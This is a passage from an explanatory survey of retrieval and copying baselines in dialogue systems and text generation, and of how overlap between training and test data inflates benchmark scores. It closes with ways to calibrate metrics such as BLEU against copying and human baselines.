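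The LSTM had the opposite fault of favouring replies that would suit almost any message, and Kannan and colleagues had to penalise them. The best balance evidently lay in between, and Henderson and colleagues used live experiments to set α.

### Copying first, generating when that fails

AliMe Chat, the small-talk component of the online retailer Alibaba's customer assistant, used both methods. The assistant received millions of questions a day, and about 5 percent of them were chat rather than business. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *AliMe Chat*, built a store of 9.2 million question-answer pairs from five months of customer-service logs, leaving out pairs that contained business terms. The system answers in three steps:

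1. Use BM25 to find the ten stored questions closest to the new one, and take their answers as candidates.
2. Run a sequence-to-sequence network over each candidate and average the probabilities it gives to the candidate's words.
3. If the best average is at least 0.19, return that answer unchanged. Otherwise, have a sequence-to-sequence network write one.

Business analysts judged the answers to 600 test questions. An answer counted as acceptable even if it suited only certain contexts or was too general.

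| System | Acceptable answers |
|---|---|
| Retrieval with BM25 alone | 47.11% |
| Generator alone | 52.02% |
| Retrieval with the neural scorer | 56.23% |
| Retrieval with the neural scorer, then the generator below the threshold | 60.01% |

The generator did better than simple retrieval but worse than retrieval with a good scorer. The full system copied a stored answer for 535 of the 600 questions and passed the other 65 to the generator. On those 65, it gave about 23 more acceptable answers than copying would have, so generation helped most where the store had no close match.

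A higher threshold, which would have sent more questions to the generator, gave slightly better accuracy. Qiu and colleagues at Alibaba kept the lower one because generated answers were harder to control and explain.

In the live test, the company split questions equally between its existing BM25 system and the new one. Analysts found 40.86 percent of 1,089 sampled BM25 answers acceptable, against 60.36 percent of 1,047 from the new system. The gap of almost 20 points is far too large to be chance, but the new system added both the scorer and the generator, and the live test doesn't show how much each contributed. Offline, the scorer accounted for about 9 of the 13 points gained. Even so, only 12 percent of the new system's live answers were fully suitable, compared with 6 percent of the old system's.

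### Rankers with many sources to choose from

Other systems collected candidates from several programs and let a ranker pick one. In the first Alexa Prize, described in *Conversational AI* (2018), Amazon let university teams' chatbots talk to owners of its Alexa devices. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes the University of Montreal's entry, MILABOT, which used 22 programs to propose replies. Most of them filled in templates, looked up facts or copied text from sources such as Reddit and newspaper comments. Only one wrote new sentences word by word, and it only asked follow-up questions. Several others contained networks designed to generate text, but MILABOT used them to rank copied replies.

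The candidate replies could be very poor. After a user mentioned having two rabbits, one retrieval program proposed "bye doggie", the generator proposed "How about the American family of it?", and a template program proposed "Hurrah! Two is a good number of rabbits."

In the summer of 2017, the team tested six ways of choosing among the candidates, each on about 200 users who rated their conversation from 1 to 5. The best method, which had learnt from simulated conversations, averaged 3.15. A simple rule, which used Amazon's question-answering service where possible and templates otherwise, averaged 2.86, and the other four methods averaged between 2.74 and 2.86. The best method chose templates less often than the other learnt methods examined, and tended to choose text retrieved from *Washington Post* comments and Google results. One of the methods that averaged 2.86 strongly favoured templates.

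This suggests that users liked richer copied text despite the risk of an irrelevant reply, but the evidence is thin. Serban and colleagues used a one-sided test. With a two-sided test, the lead over the simple rule would narrowly miss significance at the usual 5 percent level. The methods also drew replies from all 22 sources in different proportions, so the scores don't isolate the effect of retrieval.

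Live users varied with the time of day, the season and their experience of rival bots, so the team ran all six methods at the same time and warned against comparing scores across experiments. They also had to leave out conversations that users didn't rate, which were probably worse than average. Speech-recognition errors lowered scores whatever reply the bot gave.

The method that preferred templates produced the longest conversations, averaging 37.5 turns against 30.3 for the best-rated method. Some of the extra turns may have come from frustrated users repeating themselves. This is a reason for caution about XiaoIce, a social chatbot that Microsoft launched in China in 2014 and judged mainly by average turns per session.

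*The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes XiaoIce's main chat component. A search of stored conversations supplies up to 400 candidate replies, a recurrent network writes up to 20, and a search of sentences from lectures and news reports supplies up to 400 more. A ranker scores all the candidates, and the program picks at random from those that score above a threshold.

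In a laboratory test, three judges rated replies from 0 (unacceptable) to 2 (good). The paper lists 4,000 test conversations in one place and 5,000 in another. All three systems used the same ranker.

| Source of candidates | Mean rating | Unacceptable | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored conversations | 0.87 | 35.0% | 22.1% |
| Neural generator | 0.40 | 66.6% | 6.1% |
| Both | 1.09 | 23.1% | 32.3% |

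Retrieval scored more than twice as high as the generator, perhaps partly because it gave the ranker more candidates. Adding the generator still improved the combined system because the ranker could reject most of its bad replies and select the occasional good one. Over two weeks of live traffic, adding both the generator and the lecture and news sentences lengthened sessions by an average of 0.5 turns.

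Zhou and colleagues report that XiaoIce retrieved 70 percent of its replies from its own past conversations, so its generator directly wrote at most 30 percent. But people may have written much less than 70 percent, because the generator could have written some of the retrieved replies in earlier chats.

The long-term figures are even harder to interpret. Sessions averaged 5 turns in 2014 and 23 in 2016, before Microsoft added the neural generator, and still averaged 23 in 2017 and 2018, after it was added. Over the same period the company added voice calls, new countries and features for controlling household devices, which tend to shorten sessions, while the number of users rose from 150 million to 660 million. With so many changes, we can't tell from the average whether the generator helped, hurt or had no effect.

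### Vetted replies as a safeguard

Companies liked copied replies partly because they could check them in advance. Kannan and colleagues found that even common sentences from real emails could make bad suggestions. Some had poor grammar ("your the best!"), some were too familiar ("thanks hon!") and some were rude ("Leave me alone"). Blocking particular words wouldn't solve the problem, because an offensive sentence can consist entirely of ordinary words. The researchers instead restricted the LSTM to an approved list of sentences.

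To build the list, the researchers started with a few million of the most frequent sentences. They grouped these by meaning, using software that began with about 100 hand-labelled groups such as "thanks". Human raters then checked the top members of each group. Using only sentences that many people had written also protected privacy, since replies containing someone's personal details are rarely common.

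The safeguard is limited because raters judged whether a sentence belonged in its group, not whether it was safe to suggest. Anyone checking a reply in advance also can't know which message it will answer, and even a harmless phrase like "Sounds good!" would be appalling as a reply to news of a death. Smart Reply therefore also relied on its first step to filter out emails on sensitive topics.

A system that copies human replies can still say something inappropriate if nobody has checked the replies it copies. MILABOT took replies from Reddit, but the contest rules barred bots from giving their own opinions on politics or religion. The team added 315 trigger phrases linked to prepared replies, many of them to handle such questions. Microsoft used automatic filters to remove personal information and inappropriate content from XiaoIce's store, which held more than 30 billion conversation pairs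 by 2018, far too many for people to read. When no candidate was usable, XiaoIce used a reply written by editors, such as "let us talk about something else".

### Fixed replies in 2025 and 2026

*A Hybrid Retrieval-Generation Neural Conversation Model* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2019) lists control as an advantage of copying replies and being limited to a fixed set of them as a drawback. Large language models have since removed most of the faults of older generators, but systems that copy replies can still only use the ones they have stored.

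Those limits appear even in very short texts. In a sample of 10 million email replies of at most ten words and punctuation marks, Kannan and colleagues found that more than 40 percent occurred only once. Requests to an assistant vary much more. Rewriting a paragraph or fixing a program requires an output that depends on the details of the input, which a stored answer cannot provide.

The main assistants have therefore moved to generation. In February 2025 Amazon announced Alexa+, a version of its assistant built on large language models. In May 2025 Google announced suggested Gmail replies that draw on the user's past emails and files, which a fixed list of replies could not do. A language model writes these suggestions.

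Fixed replies are still used mainly where the text is short and speed matters. *A comprehensive study of on-device NLP applications* (2024) describes smart reply systems for phones that compare the message with vectors computed in advance for a set of approved responses. This takes little computing power, so a phone can do it without sending a private message to a server. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) still treats Smart Reply as one of the two main models for email suggestions, alongside Smart Compose, which completes sentences as the user types.

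Fixed text also suits answers that a company wants to approve word for word, such as refund terms or crisis helpline details. For other customer questions, retrieval-augmented generation has a model write every answer and uses stored text only as source material, whereas AliMe favored stored answers.

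## Overlap between training and test data

A neural generator's score doesn't show whether it worked out the right answers or had seen them in training. A retrieval baseline can only copy training examples, so on a task where the right output depends on the details of the input, it should fail on almost every new item. If it scores well, that suggests some test items have near-copies in the training data. The commit data, for example, had bot messages in both the training and test sets.

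### Repeated questions

Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, looked for overlap in three collections of factual questions with short answers. Natural Questions and WebQuestions came from search engines, and TriviaQA came from trivia websites. The makers of each collection had divided it at random, and no question appeared word for word in both the training and test sets.

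A program compared the answers, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles, and found that 58 to 72 percent of test questions had an answer that also occurred in training. Comparing the questions needed human judgement, so the researchers took 1,000 test questions from each collection and showed annotators up to 50 training questions with similar answers for each one. For 28 to 34 percent of the test questions, the annotators found a training question that asked the same thing. Two annotators who checked the same 100 examples agreed on 93 percent of them. In a sample of 100 matched pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two, including a pair of questions about the actor who played Pink in the film of Pink Floyd's *The Wall*.

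Lewis and colleagues then built two retrieval baselines, one using TF-IDF and the other dense embeddings. The table compares them with trained networks on Natural Questions by the percentage of answers that exactly match a reference. BART and T5-11B answer from what they learnt in training, while FiD first reads 100 retrieved Wikipedia passages.

| System | All questions | Repeated question | New question, answer seen in training | New question, new answer |
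|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| Copying, dense embeddings | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copying, TF-IDF | 22.2 | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 |

BART scored almost the same as the better copier in every column, so it had apparently learnt little beyond the question-answer pairs themselves. When each column is weighted by its share of the test, repeated questions account for about 83 percent of BART's correct answers and 45 percent of FiD's. FiD beat the better copier by 24.7 points overall but by only 1.9 on repeated questions, so its advantage comes almost entirely from new questions.

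Memorisation explains only part of the fall from left to right. Lewis and colleagues point out that common answers, such as countries and famous people, are likely to occur somewhere in training, so the last column contains more obscure answers. Even a system that had never seen the training set would probably do worse there.

### Explanations from Reddit

Overlap is harder to interpret when the answers are paragraphs, as in ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) describes a system that retrieved Wikipedia passages and wrote an answer from them. It took first place on the public leaderboard. Replacing the retrieved passages with random ones lowered its ROUGE-L score only from 24.42 to 24.20. Human judges preferred the answers based on the retrieved passages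 78 times and those based on random passages 64 times, with 51 ties, a difference that could easily be chance.

The researchers suspected that the system didn't need the passages because its training data already contained the questions. For each of 300 validation questions, which are held out from training, they retrieved the seven most similar training questions and asked crowd workers to compare them. For 81 percent of the validation questions, at least one of the seven was a paraphrase, and every validation question had a training question on a similar topic. The workers' agreement was only fair, but the researchers also checked the labels by hand. ELI5's makers had tried to remove such overlap with TF-IDF, which evidently missed most rewordings. A neural classifier trained to recognise paraphrases found a match for only 46 percent of the same questions.

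With so many repeats, copying an old answer should work well, and by ROUGE-L it did:

| Answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG, a published system that retrieves and writes | 16.1 |
| Answer to a random training question | 16.2 |
| BART with retrieved passages | 18.5 |
| The question itself, repeated five times | 20.0 |
| Longest answer to the most similar training question | 20.7 |
| Longest human answer to the question | 21.2 |
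| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |
| Best answer to the seven most similar training questions, chosen by its score | 28.5 |

Copying the nearest training example beat two published systems on ROUGE-L, but so did repeating the question five times. The copying score is therefore weak evidence that test answers leaked into the training data, since ROUGE-L also rewards long outputs that mention the right things. The new system scored higher on ROUGE-L than the longest human answers, although judges preferred those answers to the system's by 68 percent to 14.

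The overlap didn't visibly raise the system's ROUGE-L either. The system scored 24.3 on questions with a paraphrase in the training data and 24.8 on the others. The second group contained fewer than 60 questions, and ROUGE-L might be too crude to detect a real improvement. Still, a large overlap doesn't guarantee a large effect on the reported score.

### Duplicated code

Programmers copy files between projects, so collections of code contain many duplicates. In *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, Allamanis (2018) examined ten collections that researchers had used to train models. He compared files by the names and literal values they contain, using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items two files share divided by the number in either. Files that scored above fixed thresholds counted as duplicates, even if their comments or spacing differed.

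Duplicates made up between 4.7 and 68.7 percent of each collection, although its makers had already removed exact copies. Allamanis writes their effect on an average score as

reported score = (1 − d) × f + d × β

where d is the share of items that are extra copies, f is the average score over distinct items and β is the average over the extra copies. If a model gets 50 percent of distinct items right and 90 percent of the copies, and a fifth of the items are copies, it will report 58 percent.

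Allamanis tested models on test sets with and without the files that duplicated training files. A small language model predicted the next token of JavaScript code correctly 55.1 percent of the time with the duplicates and 49.1 percent without them. For names chosen by programmers, which are the hardest tokens to predict, accuracy fell from 17.7 to 8.6 percent. The accuracy of a system that recovers variable names fell from 55.0 to 34.4 percent.

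The gap widened as Allamanis made the language model larger, because a larger model can memorise more. Duplicates can therefore raise every score and also change which model appears better. He recommends running a nearest-neighbour baseline, suspecting duplication if it performs too well compared with widely used models, and splitting the data by project where possible. On one large Java collection, splitting by project cut the share of test files with a duplicate in the training data from about 24 percent to 9 percent.

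Test items that also appear in the training data aren't always a fault, because some tools will receive repeated inputs in use. People ask search engines the same questions every day, and a program that restores the names in scrambled code will often be given a popular library that was in its training data. But programmers paste copied code instead of retyping it, so an autocomplete tool doesn't have to predict it. Allamanis advises working out which inputs the finished tool will receive before deciding whether to remove duplicates.

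### Scoring by similarity to the store

A retrieval baseline's overall score can raise the alarm, but it doesn't show how much a particular model gained from overlap. The following audit gives a better idea, and needs only the test set, the store and the model's outputs:

1. For each test item, find the nearest neighbour in the store and record the similarity.
2. Sort the test items into bins by that similarity.
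3. Score the model and the retrieval baseline separately in each bin.
4. Compare the model's lead over the baseline across the bins.

The caption researchers did much the same when they compared systems on familiar and unfamiliar photographs. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, and two models each get 45.5 percent of them right:

| Similarity of nearest neighbour | Items | Copier | Model A | Model B |
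|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 300 | 5% | 10% | 35% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 400 | 20% | 35% | 44% |
| Above 0.8 | 300 | 80% | 95% | 58% |
| All | 1,000 | 33.5% | 45.5% | 45.5% |

Both models score 12 points higher than the copying baseline overall. Model A does best where the baseline does best and gets only 10 percent right on items unlike the training data, so much of its score probably comes from memorised training examples. Model B scores lower than the baseline on near-copies of training examples but 30 points higher on unfamiliar items, so it is clearly the better choice for new problems.

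If the copier scores well only in the top bin, the test set contains near-copies of training examples. If it scores well in every bin, either one output suits many inputs or the measure gives high scores too easily, as ROUGE-L does on ELI5. Scoring a random stored output gives a floor for comparison.

Items with close neighbours may simply be easier, for the same reason that common answers recur in question answering. If a model that wasn't trained on the store also does much better in the top bin, difficulty explains part of the pattern. The bins also need to be fairly large. A score of 35 percent has a standard error of nearly 3 points with 300 items and nearly 9 points with 30.

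Similarity thresholds depend on the program that computes the similarity, and someone has to read pairs on either side of them. *ThinkRetrieve* (2026), which supplies a model with retrieved reasoning, removes every stored problem whose cosine similarity to a test problem is above 0.90 and concludes that no near-duplicates remain. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the nearest remaining neighbours still had an average similarity of 0.864 and a maximum of 0.898. Those neighbours may be different problems, but the filter guarantees that no similarity exceeds 0.90, so the maximum is not evidence that the near-duplicates are gone.

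### A worked example that is almost the answer

In *GitOfThoughts*, Shekar, Abhishek and Krishnan (2026) ran a similar comparison using a language model's prompt instead of its training data. They tested two versions of Qwen2.5, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, on 200 hard competition problems. They gave the models one solved example with each problem and varied how closely the example resembled the problem. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with giving no example.

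| Solved example | Average cosine | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same problem | 1.00 | +12.0 | +28.5 |
| A paraphrase of it | 0.95 | +13.5 | +22.5 |
| Same method, different numbers | 0.72 | −4.1 | −3.6 |
| Same subject | 0.22 | −2.5 | +0.5 |
| Unrelated | 0.12 | −2.5 | +1.0 |

Only the gains in the top two rows are distinguishable from zero. An example that used the right method with different numbers didn't help, and its stored answer would have been wrong for nearly all of those problems. Shekar and colleagues conclude that the models were retrieving answers, not learning methods. The larger model was better at using a near-copy but no better at transferring a method.

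The models did not copy reliably even when the prompt contained the same problem and its full solution. The smaller model got 65 percent right and the larger one 86 percent, while a retrieval baseline would have scored close to 100.

Shekar and colleagues put the threshold at a cosine of about 0.8, but the examples on either side averaged 0.72 and 0.95, so the change could occur anywhere between those values. The change may not depend on similarity itself. Changing one number in a problem can make the old answer wrong while the cosine stays high, as with the two profit reports that differ only in the company and the percentage. Both models are much weaker than today's leading models, and the researchers don't extend their conclusion to the stronger ones.

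### When the training data are private

Auditing for overlap requires the training data, which the developers of most leading models don't publish. Outsiders can usually be sure only that test items have had many chances to get into it. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a search tool for very large collections of web text, traced some leaked items to benchmarks that had taken their questions from the web. Others came from quizzes built on a benchmark, or from blogs and papers that quoted its questions as examples. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop using the benchmark, a popular test of programming ability, because it was increasingly contaminated.

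A model's output can sometimes show that test data leaked into its training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives a model several solved examples and a test question, then lets it keep writing after it has answered. Some models then write other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. The study counts an item as leaked only if the question, any options and the reference answer all match, and none of it was in the prompt. It tested four base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) on 20 benchmarks. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 percent of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80 percent of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9 percent and under 1 percent, respectively.

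The study then marks every leaked item wrong. ERNIE's average over the benchmarks falls from 85.2 to 68.6, which moves it from first to last of the four models. DeepSeek's average falls only from 78.0 to 76.5.

This penalty is harsh, since a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score falls from 91.2 to 17.2. Given the share of leaked items, these scores imply that it solved about 92 percent of the leaked problems and 86 percent of the rest. The true effect of the leak could be as small as the difference between those two rates, but it could also be much larger, because the probe detects only exact reproduction and the model may have trained on the remaining problems too.

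Another approach is to change the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reruns 89 programming tasks with altered requirements or starting code. Kimi-K3.1-Pro falls from 83.8 to 68.0 percent, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 75.8 to 62.5. However, altered tasks may be harder, and models are sensitive to wording even without a leak. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that rewording can raise or lower scores, and that these effects can look like contamination. A drop after rewording is better evidence of a leak when rewording fresh questions doesn't also lower scores.

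### Tracing outputs to open training data

A few developers publish all their training data, which makes it possible to search the data directly for a model's outputs. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose training data contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Its index sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows. To find the longest match for a phrase, the program looks up where the phrase would fall in that order and compares it with the entries on either side. It does this from every position in the model's reply, keeps the longest and rarest matches, fetches up to ten documents for each and ranks them by BM25. Tracing an average reply of 458 tokens takes about 4.5 seconds.

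The tool found web pages with the same words as the model's statement about when the Space Needle was built. In a correct solution to a competition problem, it matched one step to the training data. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of an output, since the model might have written the same words without it.

Short matches are especially weak evidence. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, searched the full training data of three open base models with a similar program. Their test prompts were sentences that didn't occur whole in the training data, yet shared a run of about seven tokens with it on average. Barmina et al. therefore also counted outputs with a run of at least 50 matching tokens. Fewer than 1 percent of outputs contained such a run when the prompts were everyday sentences,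 compared with 9 to 14 percent when the prompt was the opening of a training document.

With no prompt, the figure ranged from 2 to 41 percent. Most of that text was material that occurs many times in the training data, such as software licences and coding exercises. These models had not been trained as chat assistants, so the rates may not apply to the products people use.

Exact matching also fails when someone changes a few words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with changed names. OLMoTrace worked well on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did, because each new name breaks the match.

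Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, compare meanings instead. They define the novelty of an output y as its distance from the closest document d in the training data C:

novelty(y) = min over d in C of [1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d))]

Here φ turns a text into a dense embedding. This is in effect output matching, with the model's output as the query and its training data as the store. The researchers retrieve 100 passages for each output and use a second program to compare them with the output more finely. They then divide the similarity by the median similarity for comparable text, usually written by people. A result above 1 means that the output is closer to the training data than the comparison text typically is.

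They applied this to SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small open models. Solutions to mathematics problems were closer to the training data than answers to general questions, as expected when there are few ways to write a solution. The larger SmolLM2 model stayed closer to its training data than the smaller one, and training to follow instructions made the outputs more novel.

An answer can also be novel because it is wrong. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, the basic model said it was harmless and scored 4.88, while the instruction-trained version warned of a blocked digestive system and scored 0.51. Davydov and colleagues count both answers as correct, although the reference says the gum passes through. They say their measure describes groups of outputs and can't establish that a model memorised a particular text.

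### Missed paraphrases and harmless overlap

Developers usually remove test items from training data by searching for shared strings of words or characters, which misses reworded versions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training data for problems that a model could solve the same way as a test problem. They used embeddings to find candidates and a language model to judge them. Every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, had at least one such match, as did 76 percent of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5 percent of the matching pairs. Embedding similarity alone wasn't enough either, since only 60 to 85 percent of sampled pairs were real matches even above a cosine of 0.8.

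Their training experiments expose a weakness in the binning audit. They trained models on data that included reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, at about 4 items in 10,000, the rate they had found for such matches in Olmo's data. Accuracy on the other half rose by 10 to 11 points. The models had apparently learnt something about how that test's puzzles work, so leaked data can raise accuracy even on items with no close neighbour in the training data. A related test showed no such gain in a version of the experiment with more duplicates, though Olmo scored near chance on it to begin with. Leaked data may therefore affect even the bottom bin of an audit, and a model's lead there may overstate how well it would do on a different test.

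Overlap can also be harmless. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) found that models often get leaked questions wrong, so it separates the leaked questions a model answers correctly from those it doesn't. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compared two ways of selecting training text and flagged every test item that shared 13 consecutive words or word pieces with the training data. On one collection, it flagged 161 of 36,934 items. Removing them changed the better method's lead from 3.11 to 3.16 points, so those items did not produce the lead. Rescoring without the suspect items takes little effort and directly measures the effect of the overlap, as long as the search has found most of it.

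## Using retrieval baselines to calibrate evaluations

Even when no test items have leaked, a BLEU score of 20 means little unless readers know what a system that can't compose a sentence would score on the same test. A retrieval baseline run to provide that score serves as a calibration baseline.

One thorough attempt to calibrate scores in this way dealt with code comments, the short notes programmers write above a function to explain what it does. From 2016, researchers trained translation networks to write these comments, treating the code as one language and the comment as another. In *Code to Comment "Translation"*, Gros, Sezhiyan and colleagues (2020) asked whether writing comments is really like translating between human languages. They compared four collections of code and comments, some of which exist in several versions, with German and English news sentences from the 2019 round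 of WMT, a yearly translation competition.

### Copying code comments

Their baseline used Solr, an open-source search engine, with its default BM25 settings. It found the stored code closest to the new code and returned its comment. The researchers did no tuning beyond removing very common words and splitting compound names into their parts, which made little difference. Each row of the table uses the version of BLEU that earlier work on that collection used, so scores can be compared within a row but not between rows.

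| Collection | Retrieval baseline | Best neural system |
|---|---|---|
| DocString1 (Python) | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| DeepCom1 (Java) | 45.6 | 44.6 |
| DocString2 (Python, shorter examples) | 32.7 | 32.5 |
| FunCom1 (Java) | 18.1 | 19.6 |
| FunCom2 (Java) | 18.2 | 19.9 |
| DeepCom2f (Java, split by project) | 32.7 | 38.2 |
| CodeNN (C#, from Stack Overflow) | 7.6 | 20.4 |
| WMT19 (German to English) | 2.2 | 42.7 |

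On FunCom2, the network that scored 19.9 beat copying by only 1.7 points. On CodeNN, a network with almost the same score got nearly three times the baseline's score. The two systems would look equally good from their neural scores alone.

An untuned search engine kept up with most of the neural networks of the time. Copying won on three of the seven code collections, but by a point or less on DeepCom1 and DocString2, and on DocString1 it beat only a plain sequence-to-sequence network. Scores also depend heavily on how the data happens to be divided. DeepCom2f's creators divided it into training and test sets in ten ways, and the baseline's score ranged from 20.6 to 48.4 across them, a much wider spread than the 5.5 points by which it trailed the best network on average.

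Gros and colleagues suspect that the baseline did well where the data repeat. CodeNN has few duplicates because it comes from Stack Overflow, where users redirect repeated questions to the original. Code comments also reuse stock phrases such as "returns true if". When the researchers replaced the most frequent three-word phrases in the references with random words, BLEU fell more on the comments than on the news sentences. A network can therefore raise its score substantially by getting a few common phrases right.

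They also drew 10,000 random pairs of inputs from each collection and checked whether similar inputs had similar outputs. Among pairs with some similarity in both inputs and outputs, the rank correlation between the two similarities was 0.70 for translation and at most 0.15 for code. This makes sense because changing a plus sign to a multiplication sign can turn a sum into a factorial, while a small change to a German sentence usually makes only a small change to its English translation.

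Copying did by far the worst on translation, although that result seems to predict that it should do best there. Random pairs are a poor guide to nearest neighbours. When the researchers counted all 10,000 pairs, the correlation for translation was only 0.02, because most news sentences have nothing in common. Similar German sentences do have similar translations, but the store rarely holds a sentence close enough to copy from. In code, most similar-looking functions need different comments, but the store often holds a function that is practically the same.

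### Affinity groups

A retrieval baseline gives one reference point. Gros and colleagues added several more by measuring how similar human-written comments on related functions are. They took the 1,000 largest projects on GitHub, drew 5,000 random pairs of functions at each level of relatedness (which they call an affinity group), and scored one comment in each pair as if it were a system's output, with the other as the reference.

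Comments from two different projects averaged a BLEU of about 3, and comments from the same project averaged a few points more. Comments from the same class (a unit of code that groups related functions) averaged 21.2. The most closely related comments, from 40 pairs of functions that do the same job in two rival libraries, averaged about 32. This figure is the least reliable because the sample is tiny and its comments are much shorter than the others.

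Judging by the same-class figure, a program that copied the comment of a random other function in the same class would score roughly as high as the best networks on FunCom or CodeNN. The comparison is loose because the pairs came from the researchers' own sample, and most published datasets no longer record which class each function came from. Researchers who build a new dataset could keep that information and make the same comparison on their own data.

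The rival libraries contain equivalent code that two people described independently, so comparing their descriptions gives a rough estimate of what a second person would score. Compared with that estimate, the 44.6 BLEU that a network reached on DeepCom1 looks too high, even allowing for differences between versions of BLEU, and a later study found the reason.

### Which BLEU, and which duplicates

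In *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained five systems to describe code and scored their outputs with six versions of BLEU from published papers. One system's score for the same set of comments ranged from 12.14 to 40.18 depending on the version. The CodeNN network trailed another network, Astattgru, by 1.1 points on the version that pools counts over the whole test set, but led by 0.5 to 1.1 points on the other five. The two strongest systems ranked the same under every version. The choice of BLEU version therefore matters mostly when systems score close together, as they do in many published improvements. Gros and colleagues had earlier found a spread of 3.6 points between versions on their same-class pairs, about twice the best network's lead over copying on FunCom2.

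Some of the differences came from bugs. An old release of NLTK, a popular language toolkit, skipped any run length with no matches instead of counting it as zero, so it gave CodeNN's comments a score of 51.98, while later releases give 26.32. Another release could return scores above 700 on a 100-point scale for very short outputs. Scoring copied outputs with the same program won't remove such an error, but it helps readers notice it, because a score of 50 would be implausibly high for a search engine.

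Shi and colleagues then had five experienced developers rate 300 comments from 0 to 4. For single comments, a smoothed version follows the ratings best, with a rank correlation of 0.54, while the unsmoothed versions reach 0.32. Averaging over sets of 100 comments raises the smoothed version's correlation to 0.65, but the pooled, unsmoothed version's is only 0.37.

Duplicates in the test data also raised the scores a great deal. One of the Java collections in this study, TL-CodeSum, seems to be the data that Gros and colleagues call DeepCom1, since both papers give 69,708 pairs for it. Shi and colleagues found exact copies of training examples in its test set, and removing them cut the test from 8,714 items to 6,449. The Transformer that copying had narrowly beaten then dropped from 45.5 to 28.4, which implies that it had scored about 94 on the removed items. The retrieval baseline's win on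 DeepCom1 was therefore a sign of a real problem in the data, a year before anyone published the duplicate count.

Duplicates also changed the ranking. As the researchers gradually returned training examples to the test set, the score of a network that also receives the most similar stored code rose sharply. They recommend testing at several rates of duplication.

### A rescaled score

One way to build the calibration into a single number is to place the model on a scale between the retrieval baseline and a person:

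rescaled score = (model − retrieval) / (human − retrieval)

A model's score can be rescaled so that 0 means it does no better than copying and 1 means it matches people. The MS COCO captioning test provides the model, human and retrieval scores needed for this, with the caption chosen by consensus among neighbours as the retrieval baseline.

| Measure | Best neural generator | Retrieval | Human | Rescaled score |
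|---|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 24.7 | 23.7 | 25.2 | 0.67 |
| BLEU | 29.1 | 27.9 | 21.7 | −0.19 |
| CIDEr | 0.912 | 0.886 | 0.854 | −0.81 |

On METEOR, the generator's score was two thirds of the way from the copying baseline's score to the human score. Because that gap is only 1.5 points, rounding in the published scores alone could put the fraction anywhere from 0.60 to 0.73, and sampling error would add to the uncertainty.

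People score lower than copying on BLEU (21.7 against 27.9), so the denominator is negative and a higher BLEU gives a lower normalized score. A poor captioner with a BLEU of 15 would get (15 − 27.9) / (21.7 − 27.9) = 2.08, twice the human level, while one with a BLEU of 40 would get −1.95. No adjustment to the formula can fix this. A measure that ranks copied captions above new human ones can't rank systems close to human level, and researchers should stop using it for that purpose. CIDEr has the same problem. Comparing the human and retrieval scores before looking at any model would have revealed the problem in 2015.

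A rescaled score can look sensible and still mislead, because it inherits the faults of the measure and the baseline. The 2015 headline network scored 28.18 on the DUC-2004 summaries, against 29.21 for people and 11.06 for BM25 retrieval, which gives a rescaled score of 0.94. If the baseline is instead the opening words of the article, which score 22.43, the network's rescaled score is 0.85. Readers would not judge its headlines to be that close to human ones. A paper that reports a rescaled score should also give the three raw scores.

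### Random, constant and same-source outputs

Retrieval is one of several baselines that can't compose new text, and each of the others measures something different. A random output from the retrieval store shows how much of a score comes from length and stock phrasing. Giving the same output for every input shows how well the single most typical text scores, as the normal X-ray template did. Copying the opening words of the input is a strong baseline for headlines, because a news story usually begins with its main point, but it can't be used for captions, where the input has no words.

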